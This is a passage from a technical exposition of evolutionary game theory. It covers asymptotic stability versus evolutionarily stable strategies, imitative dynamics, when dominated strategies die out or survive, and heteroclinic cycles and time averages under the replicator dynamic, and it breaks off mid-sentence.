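In a null contractive game, $(x-y)\cdot F(y)$ equals $(x-y)\cdot F(x)$. If $x$ is interior, this is zero because all strategies earn the same at $x$, so the relative entropy stays constant and no path that starts elsewhere reaches or approaches $x$. Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$ is an example, as is every symmetric zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. If $x$ is on the boundary and the strategies unused at $x$ earn strictly less there than those in use, the relative entropy still falls until the unused strategies have died out.

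### Stable states that are not evolutionarily stable

With two strategies, leaving aside games with ties, the asymptotically stable states are exactly the ESSs. With three, a state can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. Christopher Zeeman's example is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

All three strategies earn 2/3 at the centre, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Sandholm computes its eigenvalues under the replicator dynamic as $-\tfrac13 \pm i\tfrac{\sqrt2}{3}$. Both real parts are negative, so the centre is asymptotically stable. But users of strategy 1 earn 0 against each other, while the even mixture earns $-4/3$ against them, so the centre is not even an NSS. Haigh's result also rules it out as an ESS, because an interior ESS cannot coexist with another equilibrium, and everyone using strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium.

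Since that strict equilibrium attracts nearby paths, the centre of Zeeman's game doesn't attract the whole interior. Weibull has an example in which the stable state does:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

This is Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 3$, except that strategy 3 earns 4 against itself instead of 1. The only Nash equilibrium is $x = (3, 8, 7)/18$, where every strategy earns 43/18. Against strategy 3, $x$ earns 68/18, or about 3.78, while strategy 3 earns 4, so $x$ is not an NSS. The eigenvalues at $x$ are $-\tfrac19 \pm i\tfrac{5\sqrt5}{9}$, and Weibull reports that every interior path spirals in to $x$. Near $x$, each turn takes about 5 units of time and cuts the remaining distance by a little over 40 per cent.

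A formula for the eigenvalues explains how this can happen. In a three-strategy game with a payoff matrix, the two eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium add up to

$$\sum_i x_iA_{ii} - x\cdot Ax,$$

which is what agents would earn on average if they met only users of their own strategy, minus what they do earn. In Weibull's game this is $39/18 - 43/18 = -2/9$, and in Zeeman's it is $0 - 2/3$. When the eigenvalues are a complex pair, each real part is half the sum, so a negative sum is enough for stability. An ESS has to be superior in every direction. A spiralling path passes through all directions in turn, and it can lose ground in some of them and regain more in others. In both games the relative entropy rises during part of each turn.

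There is no rotation, and so no such compensation, when the payoff matrix is symmetric, meaning that both players in a match always earn the same. The average payoff then rises along every moving path, at twice the variance of payoffs across the population. If $x$ is asymptotically stable, paths from nearby states converge to it, so $x$ has a higher average payoff than any of those states. Let $x+z$ be one of them. The state $x+2z$ is also near $x$, so its average payoff is lower than that of $x$, which gives $4z\cdot Ax + 4z\cdot Az < 0$. Dividing by four gives $z\cdot A(x+z) < 0$. This is the condition for local superiority, so every asymptotically stable state in these games is an ESS.

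### Letting agents play mixed strategies

The two concepts differ in who competes with whom. The definition of an ESS compares a group that plays $x$ with a group that plays $y$, and each group keeps its own mixture. Under the replicator dynamic, no group plays $x$. When extra users of strategy 3 enter the population in Weibull's example, the shares of strategies 1 and 2 shift in response, and strategy 2 does very well against the newcomers.

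We can restore the original contest by letting agents inherit or copy mixed strategies. Choose a finite list of strategies, pure or mixed, and let the replicator dynamic act on the shares of agents who use each of them. If the list consists of $x$ and the pure strategy 3 from Weibull's example, and $q$ is the share of agents who use strategy 3, then

$$\dot q = q(1-q)\cdot q\Big(4 - \frac{68}{18}\Big) = \frac29\,q^2(1-q).$$

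The mutants earn no more than the incumbents against incumbents, but 2/9 more against mutants. They take over from any positive starting share, though growing from 1 per cent to one half takes about 460 units of time.

Thomas, Cressman and Weissing proved in general that a strategy $x$ is an ESS exactly when the state in which the population's average behaviour is $x$ is asymptotically stable for every finite list of strategies that can produce $x$ as a mixture. Compositions of the list that produce the same average behaviour count as one state. It is easy to show that this stability implies that $x$ is an ESS. With only $x$ and a mutant $y$ on the list, the share of $y$ falls exactly when $x$ earns more than $y$ against the current mixture, which is the condition for $x$ to resist invasion by $y$.

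ESS is exactly the right concept if agents can adopt another agent's randomising device. It is sufficient for stability but not necessary when they see and copy only pure actions.

### How far the proof extends to other imitative dynamics

Under a general imitative dynamic, $\dot y_i = y_i\,G_i(y)$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}H_x(y) = -\,x\cdot G(y).$$

The proof therefore works if $x\cdot G(y) > 0$ for every nearby state $y \ne x$. This is Weibull's angle condition, which requires $x$ and the vector of growth rates $G(y)$ to form an acute angle. Aggregate monotonic dynamics satisfy it at every ESS, because for them $x\cdot G(y)$ is a positive speed times the payoff advantage of $x$ over $y$, which is positive near an ESS. It is not obvious that other imitative dynamics satisfy it, because payoff monotonicity ranks the growth rates of pure strategies and the angle condition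 concerns the growth rate of a mixture.

Near an interior equilibrium, however, payoff monotonicity makes the difference between two strategies' growth rates, to first order, a multiple of the difference between their payoffs. Cressman proved in 1997 that this multiple, $c \ge 0$, is the same for every pair, so monotonicity determines the growth-rate differences to first order except for one constant. With three strategies, the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 add up to the difference between 1 and 3, both for growth rates and for payoffs. If $F_1 - F_2$ and $F_2 - F_3$ vary independently near the equilibrium, the three multiples must therefore be equal.

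The eigenvalues of the imitative dynamic are then $c$ times those of the replicator dynamic. With $\eta = 0.1$, the imitative logit dynamic has $c = 10$, so the centre of Zeeman's game has eigenvalues $-\tfrac{10}{3} \pm i\tfrac{10\sqrt2}{3}$. At a boundary equilibrium, the same argument applies within the face, and the transversal eigenvalues are negative if the equilibrium is a regular ESS. A regular ESS is therefore asymptotically stable under every imitative dynamic, apart from degenerate cases, as Sandholm sets out. Sandholm also proved that it is asymptotically stable under the Smith, Brown-von Neumann-Nash and best response dynamics, so this sufficient condition for local stability barely depends on how agents revise.

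Near a regular interior ESS $x$, the relative entropy can also serve as a local Lyapunov function for other imitative dynamics, although Sandholm wrote in 2010 that no one knew how to generalise it to them. Since $y\cdot G(y) = 0$, $x\cdot G(y)$ equals $(x-y)\cdot G(y)$. The growth rates are zero at $x$, so the leading term depends only on their first derivatives there. By Cressman's theorem, this term is $c$ times the payoff advantage of $x$. If $c > 0$, the angle condition holds near $x$ and the relative entropy falls.

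### When linearisation says nothing

These results assume hyperbolicity, so they exclude equilibria where an eigenvalue has zero real part. This can happen when $c = 0$. For example, if agents copy at a rate proportional to the cube of the payoff gap, all growth rates have zero first derivatives at an interior equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove this rule gives $\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2x)^3$. The even split is still asymptotically stable, but the population no longer converges to it exponentially.

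In other cases the replicator dynamic itself has eigenvalues without a real part, as at the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$. Other imitative dynamics can then behave differently. Suppose agents imitate success, and the growth rate of strategy $i$ is $f(F_i)$ minus the population mean of $f$, with

$$f(F) = F - \tfrac14(F-1)^2.$$

This function increases over the range of payoffs in the game, so the dynamic is payoff monotonic. But it is concave, and relative to a draw, a loss lowers $f$ by 1.25 while a win raises it by only 0.75. The relative entropy of the centre now changes at the rate

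$$\tfrac94\,\big(y_1-\tfrac13\big)\big(y_2-\tfrac13\big)\big(y_3-\tfrac13\big).$$

The product is positive towards the corners and negative towards the midpoints of the edges. Paths near the centre bulge towards the corners, so over a full turn the positive part outweighs the negative part. The population therefore spirals outwards, and the neutrally stable state has become unstable.

The global result can also fail under this rule. If the payoff for a win rises slightly, to 2.1, the game becomes strictly contractive and the centre is an interior ESS. By Cressman's theorem, the centre is asymptotically stable under the same rule. At $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, however, the relative entropy rises at rate 0.047, whereas under the replicator dynamic it would fall at rate 0.016. Near a corner, the next strategy to take over grows at a rate of about 0.80, while the one the population has just left shrinks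 at 1.25. Rare strategies therefore lose more than they regain, so an interior path that starts close enough to the boundary gets closer to it with every cycle and does not converge to the centre. Hofbauer and Sandholm had remarked that convergence under the replicator dynamic does not seem robust to changes in the revision protocol.

In *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, Zusai (2020) concludes that resistance to invasion does not guarantee stability under imitation. If a strategy has more users than in equilibrium, its payoff falls in a game of this kind, which should drive agents away. But imitators also meet its users more often, which draws agents towards it for reasons unrelated to payoff. Zusai's conclusion is right for the whole simplex and for degenerate equilibria. It is too pessimistic near a regular ESS, where the payoff effect outweighs the effect of more frequent meetings under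 every imitative dynamic unless linearisation fails.

### A geometric reading

The relative entropy looks like a lucky guess, but it belongs to a particular way of measuring distance between populations. The Shahshahani metric gives a small movement $z$ from an interior state $x$ the squared length $\sum_i z_i^2/x_i$, so a given change in a rare strategy's share counts for more than the same change in a common one's. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2018), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, let the population choose its direction by weighing payoffs against this cost. It maximises

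$$\sum_i F_i(x)\,z_i - \frac12\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{x_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i = 0.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $z_i = x_i\,(F_i(x) - \mu)$. The constraint implies that $\mu$ is the average payoff, so this is the replicator dynamic.

Other cost functions give other dynamics. Suppose the cost has the form $\tfrac12\sum_i h''(x_i)\,z_i^2$ for some convex function $h$. The matching measure of how far $y$ is from the target $x$ is the Bregman divergence, the sum over strategies of

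$$h(x_i) - h(y_i) - h'(y_i)(x_i - y_i).$$

With $h(s) = s\log s$ this is the relative entropy, and with $h(s) = \tfrac12 s^2$ it is half the squared Euclidean distance, the case for the projection dynamic. At interior states, its rate of change is always $-(x-y)\cdot F(y)$, the same expression as before. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm use this to prove, for the whole family of dynamics, that an ESS is locally stable and that paths converge to equilibrium in strictly contractive games.

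The family overlaps little with the imitative dynamics. With the cost $\tfrac12\sum_i z_i^2/x_i^2$, absent strategies still stay absent, but a strategy's growth rate depends on its own share as well as its payoff. This can break payoff monotonicity. In 1-2-3 coordination at $(0.26, 0.44, 0.30)$, strategy 2 earns 0.88 and grows at rate 0.050, while strategy 3 earns more, 0.90, but grows at only 0.040. The entropy argument still holds under such a change in the cost of motion. Payoff monotonicity without such a cost function guarantees only the local part of the result.

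## Dominated strategies: which ones die out

Some strategies may die out even when the population never converges. The natural candidates are dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the rest of the population does.

A pure or mixed strategy $y$ strictly dominates strategy $i$ if $y \cdot F(x) > F_i(x)$ at every population state $x$. It weakly dominates $i$ if it never earns less than $i$ and earns more at some state. Iterated dominance means deleting all dominated strategies, then deleting any that become dominated in the smaller game, and repeating until no dominated strategies remain. In a two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some state exactly when no pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Weibull therefore interprets the elimination of strictly dominated strategies as selection against behaviour that no belief about the opponent could justify.

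A mixture can dominate a strategy that no pure strategy dominates. Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer added a fourth strategy to Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0.35$:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1 | 2.35 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| Paper | 2.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The even mixture of Rock, Scissors and Paper earns about 1.117 against each of those three and 0.1 against Fourth, so it strictly dominates Fourth. But when almost everyone plays Rock, the average payoff is about 1 and Fourth earns 1.1. A strictly dominated strategy can therefore grow under the replicator dynamic, so it isn't obvious that it must die out.

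### Akin's theorem

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that it does die out if every strategy is present at the start. Suppose $y$ strictly dominates $i$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its smallest advantage at any state. This is positive because payoffs are continuous and the simplex is closed and bounded. Along an interior path, the function

$$v(x) = \log x_i - \sum_j y_j \log x_j$$

changes at the rate $F_i(x) - y\cdot F(x) \le -\varepsilon$, because the average payoff cancels. So $v$ falls without limit. Logarithms of shares are never positive, so $\log x_i \le v$, and

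$$x_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{x_i(0)}{\prod_j x_j(0)^{y_j}}\; e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

In the game above, $\varepsilon$ is 1/60. If all four strategies start with equal shares, Fourth's share falls below 1 per cent within 277 units of time, even if the other three are still cycling.

The starting shares of the dominating strategies appear in the denominator of the bound. Each thousandfold cut in Paper's starting share multiplies the bound by ten, so the bound takes 138 more units of time to fall to a given level. If Paper is missing at the start, the bound is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Rock then drives out Scissors, and the population converges to half Rock and half Fourth, with everyone earning 0.55. Paper would earn 1.225 there, but no one plays it. The mixture still dominates Fourth in the full game, but the population can't produce that mixture without Paper.

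### Iterated dominance

Samuelson and Zhang extended the theorem to iterated dominance. Weibull illustrates it with this game:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Strategies 1 and 3 both strictly dominate strategy 2. Strategy 1 does not dominate strategy 3, because strategy 3 earns more against strategy 2. At $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$, strategy 3 has the highest growth rate, 1.49 against 0.99 for strategy 1. But strategy 2 dies out, and strategy 1 earns more than strategy 3 whenever fewer than half the agents use strategy 2. The log-ratio argument then applies again, so every interior path converges to the state where everyone uses strategy 1.

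The general proof works the same way. After finitely many rounds of elimination, the deleted strategies are too rare to reverse the next payoff comparison. The rounds overlap in time, and agents need not reason about what others will do.

The theorem applies to the strategies that agents copy or inherit, which may be more complicated than the actions we observe. Weibull describes a version of this game with added agents who recognise each opponent's type and play a best reply to it. They play 3 against a user of strategy 2, who then earns 4, and they play 1 against each other. From some starting states, the population converges to one third users of strategy 2 and two thirds recognisers. Strategy 2 survives because the recognisers play 3 against it, so it is not dominated in the enlarged game. If agents can also imitate the outward signs of a strategy-2 user while playing best replies, and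 all such rules are present at the start, the dominated action disappears again.

### What payoff monotonicity guarantees

Under a general imitative dynamic, the logarithm of $x_i/x_j$ changes at the rate $G_i - G_j$. If the pure strategy $j$ strictly dominates $i$, payoff monotonicity makes this difference negative at every state, and by continuity it stays below some negative constant. So $i$ dies out along every interior path, as John Nachbar showed. The result extends to iterated dominance as long as the dominating strategy in every round is pure.

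The proof fails when only a mixture dominates $i$, because payoff monotonicity doesn't compare the growth rates of mixtures. In an example by Jonas Björnerstedt, such a strategy survives. Dissatisfied agents copy a randomly chosen person, but almost nobody is dissatisfied except the users of the worst-paid strategy. In the limiting case, only those users reconsider.

Suppose that in Dekel and Scotchmer's game 59 per cent of the population plays Rock, 30 per cent Scissors, 10 per cent Paper and 1 per cent Fourth. Scissors earns the least, so under this rule it shrinks at rate 0.70 while the other three strategies each grow at rate 0.30. The even mixture of Rock, Scissors and Paper earns more than Fourth, but its mean growth rate is about −0.03. Fourth earns the least only when the other three are nearly balanced, and the dynamic leads away from those states. The population therefore keeps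 oscillating, and Fourth repeatedly reaches a significant share.

### Convex monotonicity

The result holds again under convex monotonicity, which requires a mixture that earns more than a pure strategy to grow faster than that strategy. Akin's proof then works with growth rates in place of payoffs. The imitative logit dynamic is convex monotonic, so it eliminates every strictly dominated pure strategy when it starts from an interior state.

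Viossat uses a population facing an outside opponent to show why convexity matters. Suppose the opponent alternates between two actions for long, equal periods. Strategy 1 earns 2 against the first action and 0 against the second, strategy 2 earns the reverse, and strategy 3 always earns 0.9. The even mixture of strategies 1 and 2 always earns 1, so it strictly dominates strategy 3. Suppose also that growth depends on $f(F) = F - \tfrac14(F-1)^2$, the concave function that made Rock-Paper-Scissors spiral outwards. Strategies 1 and 2 then average $(1.75 - 0.25)/2 = 0.75$, while strategy 3 gets a constant 0.8975 and takes over. Because the payoffs of strategies 1 and 2 vary, the concave function lowers their average from 1 to 0.75, which outweighs strategy 3's payoff disadvantage of 0.1.

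A single-population game can generate its own fluctuations. Hofbauer and Weibull prove that convex monotonicity is "essentially necessary" for eliminating strictly dominated strategies. They show that if each strategy's growth rate is a function of its current payoff and the dynamic is not convex monotonic, then a strictly dominated strategy survives in some game from a large set of interior states. Their game has the same structure as Dekel and Scotchmer's.

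If Fourth's payoff against the other three strategies is lowered from 1.1 to 1.01, each edge between one of these strategies and Fourth has a rest point where Fourth's share is 1/11. Under the concave rule, the strategy that takes over next grows at rate 0.90 near such a point, while the one the population has just left shrinks at rate 1.15. Paths that start close enough therefore approach a cycle connecting the three rest points. They spend longer and longer near each one, and Fourth's share keeps returning to about 1/11. Under the replicator dynamic, Fourth dies out in the same game.

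The necessity result guarantees only that a dominated strategy can survive in some game. It does not show that survival is common, or that it occurs under a non-convex rule when the population converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Viossat proves a matching result for mixtures that a pure strategy dominates. Under concave monotonicity, at least one of the strategies in such a mixture must be rare at any late enough time. For example, suppose strategies 1 and 2 each earn 3 against themselves and 0 against anything else, while strategy 3 earns 2 against either of them and 1 against itself. Strategy 3 strictly dominates the even mixture of 1 and 2, though it dominates neither of them alone, so the product $x_1x_2$ goes to zero and strategies 1 and 2 can't both remain common.

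### Weak dominance

If $y$ only weakly dominates $i$, its advantage can disappear as the population changes. Suppose $y$ earns $\varepsilon$ more than $i$ against strategy $j$. Under the replicator dynamic, the log-ratio function then satisfies

$$v(x(t)) \;\le\; v(x(0)) - \varepsilon \int_0^t x_j(s)\,ds.$$

If the integral grows without limit, strategy $i$ dies out. If it stays finite, strategy $j$ dies out, because $j$'s share changes at a bounded speed and the integral would grow without limit if that share kept returning to a fixed positive level. This is Weibull's condition that, along every interior path, either the weakly dominated strategy dies out or so does every strategy against which it does worse than $y$.

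Under the replicator dynamic, if all strategies are initially present and one is weakly dominated by another, then either the dominated strategy dies out or every strategy against which it earns strictly less than the dominating one does. In a two-strategy game where agents earn 1 except when two users of strategy 2 meet and earn 0, strategy 2 does worse than strategy 1 only against itself. Both alternatives therefore imply that strategy 2 dies out. It does so slowly because its payoff disadvantage shrinks with its share of the population.

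Weibull's three-strategy example has a survivor:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 2 but earns more than it only against strategy 3. The ratio $x_3/x_1$ falls as $e^{-t}$, so strategy 3 dies out quickly and the other two end up with equal payoffs. If all three strategies start with equal shares, the population approaches 61 per cent strategy 1 and 39 per cent strategy 2. Depending on the starting state, strategy 2's share can approach any value strictly between zero and one.

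In some games, payoff monotonic dynamics also select against iteratively weakly dominated strategies. Bernergård and Mohlin give sufficient conditions for this and apply them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

### Separate generations

Dekel and Scotchmer devised their game to show that the replicator dynamic can fail to eliminate a strictly dominated strategy when generations are separate. If every agent has $B$ offspring in addition to those earned in the game, the shares in the next generation are

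$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t)\,\frac{B + F_i(x(t))}{B + \bar F(x(t))}.$$

Under the original assumption that $B = 0$, Fourth survives from every interior state unless the other three strategies start with exactly equal shares. The population cycles outwards, and Fourth's share repeatedly approaches one half.

The log-ratio now changes with $\log(B + F_i)$ instead of $F_i$, and the logarithm is concave. Near the state where everyone plays Rock, with $B = 1$, the logarithms for Rock, Scissors and Paper average 0.63, while the logarithm for Fourth is 0.74, so Fourth gains on the mixture although it earns less. With $B = 30$, the logarithm is so nearly linear over the range of payoffs that the mixture gains on Fourth there. Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel showed that, in any given game, a large enough $B$ restores the elimination of dominated strategies. Discrete time alone is therefore not enough for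 a dominated strategy to survive, but it can survive when the changes from one generation to the next are large.

### When agents can try unused strategies

Letting agents choose unused strategies removes the rest points that are not Nash equilibria, but it also weakens selection against dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, show that even a strategy dominated by another pure strategy can survive. Building on work by Ulrich Berger and Hofbauer, they add a copy of Scissors, called Twin, to a Rock-Paper-Scissors game in which losing costs more than winning gains:

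| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d | −d |

When $d = 0$, Scissors and Twin always earn the same. Under the Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, equal numbers of agents switch to each of them, whatever their current shares, and their users leave at the same rate. Their shares therefore become equal. The population keeps cycling instead of settling at a Nash equilibrium, and the share of each of these two strategies repeatedly exceeds one sixth. A small positive $d$ makes Scissors strictly dominate Twin but shifts the cycle only slightly, so Twin survives from most starting states.

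Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, the ratio between the population shares of two strategies with identical payoffs never changes. Any positive $d$ then makes the ratio of Twin to Scissors fall steadily to zero.

The proof covers only small values of $d$, so Hofbauer and Sandholm also ran simulations. The table gives the largest disadvantage at which Twin still repeatedly reaches a given share:

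| Share repeatedly reached by Twin | Brown-von Neumann-Nash | Smith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | $d = 0.14$ | $d = 0.31$ |
| 5 per cent | $d = 0.19$ | $d = 0.47$ |
| 1 per cent | $d = 0.22$ | $d = 0.66$ |

These are substantial disadvantages in a game where a win has a payoff of 1. Twin does better under the Smith dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own. An agent doing badly with Rock or Paper may switch to Twin even when Twin's payoff is below the population average.

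Their general theorem covers every dynamic with four properties:

- the velocity depends continuously on payoffs and the state, in the Lipschitz sense;
- the dynamic has positive correlation;
- only Nash equilibria are rest points;
- an unused best reply enters the population at any state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

For the proof, Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a single game in which all these dynamics cycle. This hypnodisk game has three strategies and non-linear payoffs. Near the centre of the triangle, common strategies earn higher payoffs, which pushes the population outwards. Far from the centre, rare strategies earn higher payoffs, which pushes it inwards. In the ring between, the payoff vectors gradually rotate from one pattern to the other. Positive correlation forces every path except the one resting at the centre into this ring, which contains no rest point. When a slightly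 inferior twin of one strategy is added to the game, the twin survives from most starting states, though the theorem guarantees only that its share stays above some positive level.

The theorem does not apply to the exact best response dynamic, because that dynamic is discontinuous. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, so agents switch away from it but never to it. But if agents choose among all strategies with a little random noise, the dominated twin can again persist in significant numbers.

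Hofbauer and Sandholm also simulated a combined dynamic, with weight 9/10 on the replicator dynamic and 1/10 on the Smith dynamic, in a version of the game where a loss has a payoff of −1.1. The dominated twin survived again. Adding some direct comparison to imitation can therefore make all rest points Nash equilibria but also allow a dominated strategy to persist.

### Survival under imitation alone

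Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can survive even when no unused strategy can enter. Besides the rule in which agents list the strategies they have met, they consider one in which agents look for a strategy other than their own. An agent who meets someone using the same strategy tries again, up to $m$ meetings in total. Repeated attempts raise everyone's chance of finding an alternative, but by a larger factor for users of a common strategy, which favours rare strategies.

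Suppose two strategies always pay $u_1 > u_2 > 0$, and agents copy the alternative they find at a rate equal to its payoff. With $m = 2$, the flows in the two directions balance when

$$\frac{u_2}{u_1} = \frac{1 + x_2}{1 + x_1}.$$

If strategy 2 earns 80 per cent as much as strategy 1, it settles at one third of the population. It survives whenever it earns more than half as much as strategy 1 or, for general $m$, whenever $u_2 > u_1/m$.

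The copying rule in this example is questionable because agents ignore their own payoff and some move to a worse strategy. The resulting rest point isn't a Nash equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore turn to agents who copy only strategies that earn more than their own. With two strategies, the dominated one must die out, but in the hypnodisk game with an inferior twin, the twin can survive. By moving the centre of the game and making the twin's disadvantage small enough, they can keep its long-run share above any chosen level below one half.

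Sampling can also favour common strategies, for example when agents consider the strategy that most people they meet use. In some games, a dominated strategy that starts out more common than its twin can then remain in use by almost the whole population. Researchers on cooperation had already found, similarly, that conformity lets cooperation survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In simulations of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game with Twin, agents made up to four attempts and copied in proportion to the payoff gap. With $d = 0.04$ and $d = 0.08$, paths from two starting states approached what looked like the same cycle, with Twin still present. In another simulation, a population faced an outside opponent who alternated between two actions. One strategy did well against the first action, another did well against the second, and a third always earned slightly less than the second strategy. This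 dominated strategy averaged about 20 per cent of the population when its disadvantage was 0.05 and about 10 per cent when its disadvantage was 0.1.

### Does imitation select for rationality?

Standard imitative dynamics eliminate pure strategies that another pure strategy strictly dominates, but this depends both on agents preferring higher payoffs and on how they find people to copy. If agents sample everyone with equal probability, strategies with equal payoffs grow at equal rates. Even a slight sampling bias makes these rates differ, so a dominated strategy may survive if its payoff disadvantage is too small to outweigh a bias in its favor.

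A larger disadvantage takes more sampling bias to offset. In any given game, payoff monotonicity ensures that the dominating pure strategy's growth rate exceeds the dominated strategy's by at least some $\delta > 0$. If biased sampling changes every growth rate by less than $\delta/2$, the dominated strategy still dies out. Imitation with nearly unbiased sampling therefore reliably removes clearly inferior strategies, but it does not reliably remove every strategy that a rational player would reject.

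Under rules that compare payoffs, a strictly dominated strategy can survive only if the population also keeps fluctuating. If the population converges from an interior state under these rules, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no one plays a strictly dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that agents who recognise a dominated strategy would avoid it. In large games, however, recognising one may require comparing payoffs across many population states, while an imitator sees only what a few people are earning now.

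## Cycles, time averages and chaos

Under the replicator dynamic, Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a \le 0$ has a Nash equilibrium that almost no population approaches. When $a = 0$, the product of the three shares stays constant, so every interior path follows a closed curve, except the rest point at the centre. Circuits close to the centre take about $2\pi\sqrt3 \approx 10.9$ units of time. Larger ones take longer because the population moves slowly near the corners. A population that starts at $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ keeps returning to that state, and each strategy's share varies between 3.4 and 80 per cent. If a disturbance moves the population to another closed curve, it stays on the new curve.

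### The boundary cycle

When $a$ is negative, the product falls and the population spirals out towards the edges. If almost everyone plays Rock, Rock users earn about 1, a rare Paper user earns about $2 + a$ and a rare Scissors user earns about 0. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of about $1 + a$, and Scissors' share shrinks at a rate of about 1.

If the population stays near this corner for $T$ units of time, Scissors shrinks by a factor of $e^T$. Paper then takes over, and Scissors grows back at the slower rate $1 + a$, which takes $T/(1+a)$ units of time. Each stay is therefore about $1/(1+a)$ times as long as the one before.

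With $a = -1/2$, each stay lasts twice as long as the one before. If one lasts 10 units, the tenth after it lasts about 10,000. A finite population could not sustain this pattern, because strategies would die out during the long stays. In a population of a million, a strategy that is common when a stay begins would be down to about one user after 14 units. If Scissors dies out while nearly everyone plays Rock, Paper takes over permanently.

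The limit of such a path is the whole loop of three corners and three edges, called a heteroclinic cycle. Each corner is a saddle, attracting in one direction and repelling in another. In most differential equations such a loop is a coincidence, because a small change to the equation would normally make the path leaving one saddle miss the next. Support invariance prevents this. A path on the edge between Rock and Paper can't leave that edge, and Paper earns more than Rock everywhere on it, so the path must approach the all-Paper corner. The loop therefore survives small changes in payoffs, and every payoff monotonic dynamic has it.

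Whether the loop attracts interior paths depends on the rates of growth and decline. Hofbauer and Sigmund report Zeeman's result for games in which the three wins and the three losses may all differ. Measure each win and loss from the payoff to a draw. Under the replicator dynamic:

- if the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses, the interior equilibrium attracts every interior path;
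- if the products are equal, the other interior paths are closed;
- if the product of the losses is larger, they all approach the boundary loop.

Even a little mutation breaks the loop, because agents keep reintroducing the missing strategies. With additive mutation at rate $\mu$ and $a < 0$, the stays stop lengthening once they last about $\log(1/\mu)/(1+a)$. For $a = -1/2$ and $\mu = 10^{-6}$, this limit is about 28 units of time.

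### The time-average theorem

A population that never settles can still have a predictable average. Write

$$X(T) = \frac1T\int_0^T x(t)\,dt$$

for the average state up to time $T$. Suppose payoffs are linear, the game has exactly one interior equilibrium $x^*$, and some $\delta > 0$ exists such that every share stays above $\delta$ along the path. Then $X(T)$ converges to $x^*$ under the replicator dynamic. *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) credits the theorem to Schuster and colleagues.

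To prove it, integrate the growth rate of strategy $i$ and divide by $T$:

$$\frac{\log x_i(T) - \log x_i(0)}{T} = \big(A\,X(T)\big)_i - \frac1T\int_0^T \bar F(x(t))\,dt.$$

The first term on the right follows from linearity, since the average payoff to $i$ over time equals its payoff against the average state. On the left, both logarithms lie between $\log\delta$ and 0, so the quotient goes to zero. The last term doesn't depend on $i$, so all strategies earn the same payoff against any limit point $y$ of the averages. Every share in $y$ is at least $\delta$, so $y$ is an interior equilibrium and must be $x^*$. Since the averages have only one possible limit point, they converge to it.

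The same equation shows that the long-run average payoff equals the payoff at $x^*$. For the population that starts at $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ with $a = 0$, each strategy's share averages one third over a circuit, and agents earn 1 on average.

The theorem can fail without linearity, and Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, cite a three-player counterexample. It can also fail for other imitative dynamics. Along a path that stays away from the boundary, each strategy's growth rate still averages zero, but growth rates are generally non-linear in the state, so the average state need not be an equilibrium.

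### An average that keeps moving

When $a < 0$, interior paths approach the boundary and the logarithms on the left grow in proportion to time, so the proof fails. The lengths of the stays give the average instead. With $a = -1/2$, each stay is twice as long as the previous one. At the end of a long stay near Rock, the population has therefore spent about $4/7$ of its history near Rock, $2/7$ near Scissors and $1/7$ near Paper.

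During the next stay, near Paper, the average moves in a straight line towards the all-Paper corner until Paper's share of the average reaches $4/7$. The average keeps going around a triangle and never converges. Each side takes as long as everything before it, so an observer who stopped at an arbitrary time might think the average had almost settled.

At the central equilibrium, agents would earn $1 + a/3 = 5/6$. The cycling population earns more because it spends nearly all its time near corners, where most meetings are draws and the average payoff is close to 1.

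### The link to best-response motion

The triangle also arises when agents optimise. Under the best response dynamic, $\dot x = b - x$, the population moves straight towards the current best reply $b$ and turns when another strategy becomes the best reply. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a < 0$, it settles on a closed triangular path called the Shapley triangle, after Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example of learning that fails to converge. For $a = -1/2$, one corner has Rock at $4/7$, Scissors at $2/7$ and Paper at $1/7$. The best reply changes there because Rock and Paper both earn 1.

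Hofbauer and colleagues explain the coincidence. The replicator dynamic with linear payoffs has the implicit solution

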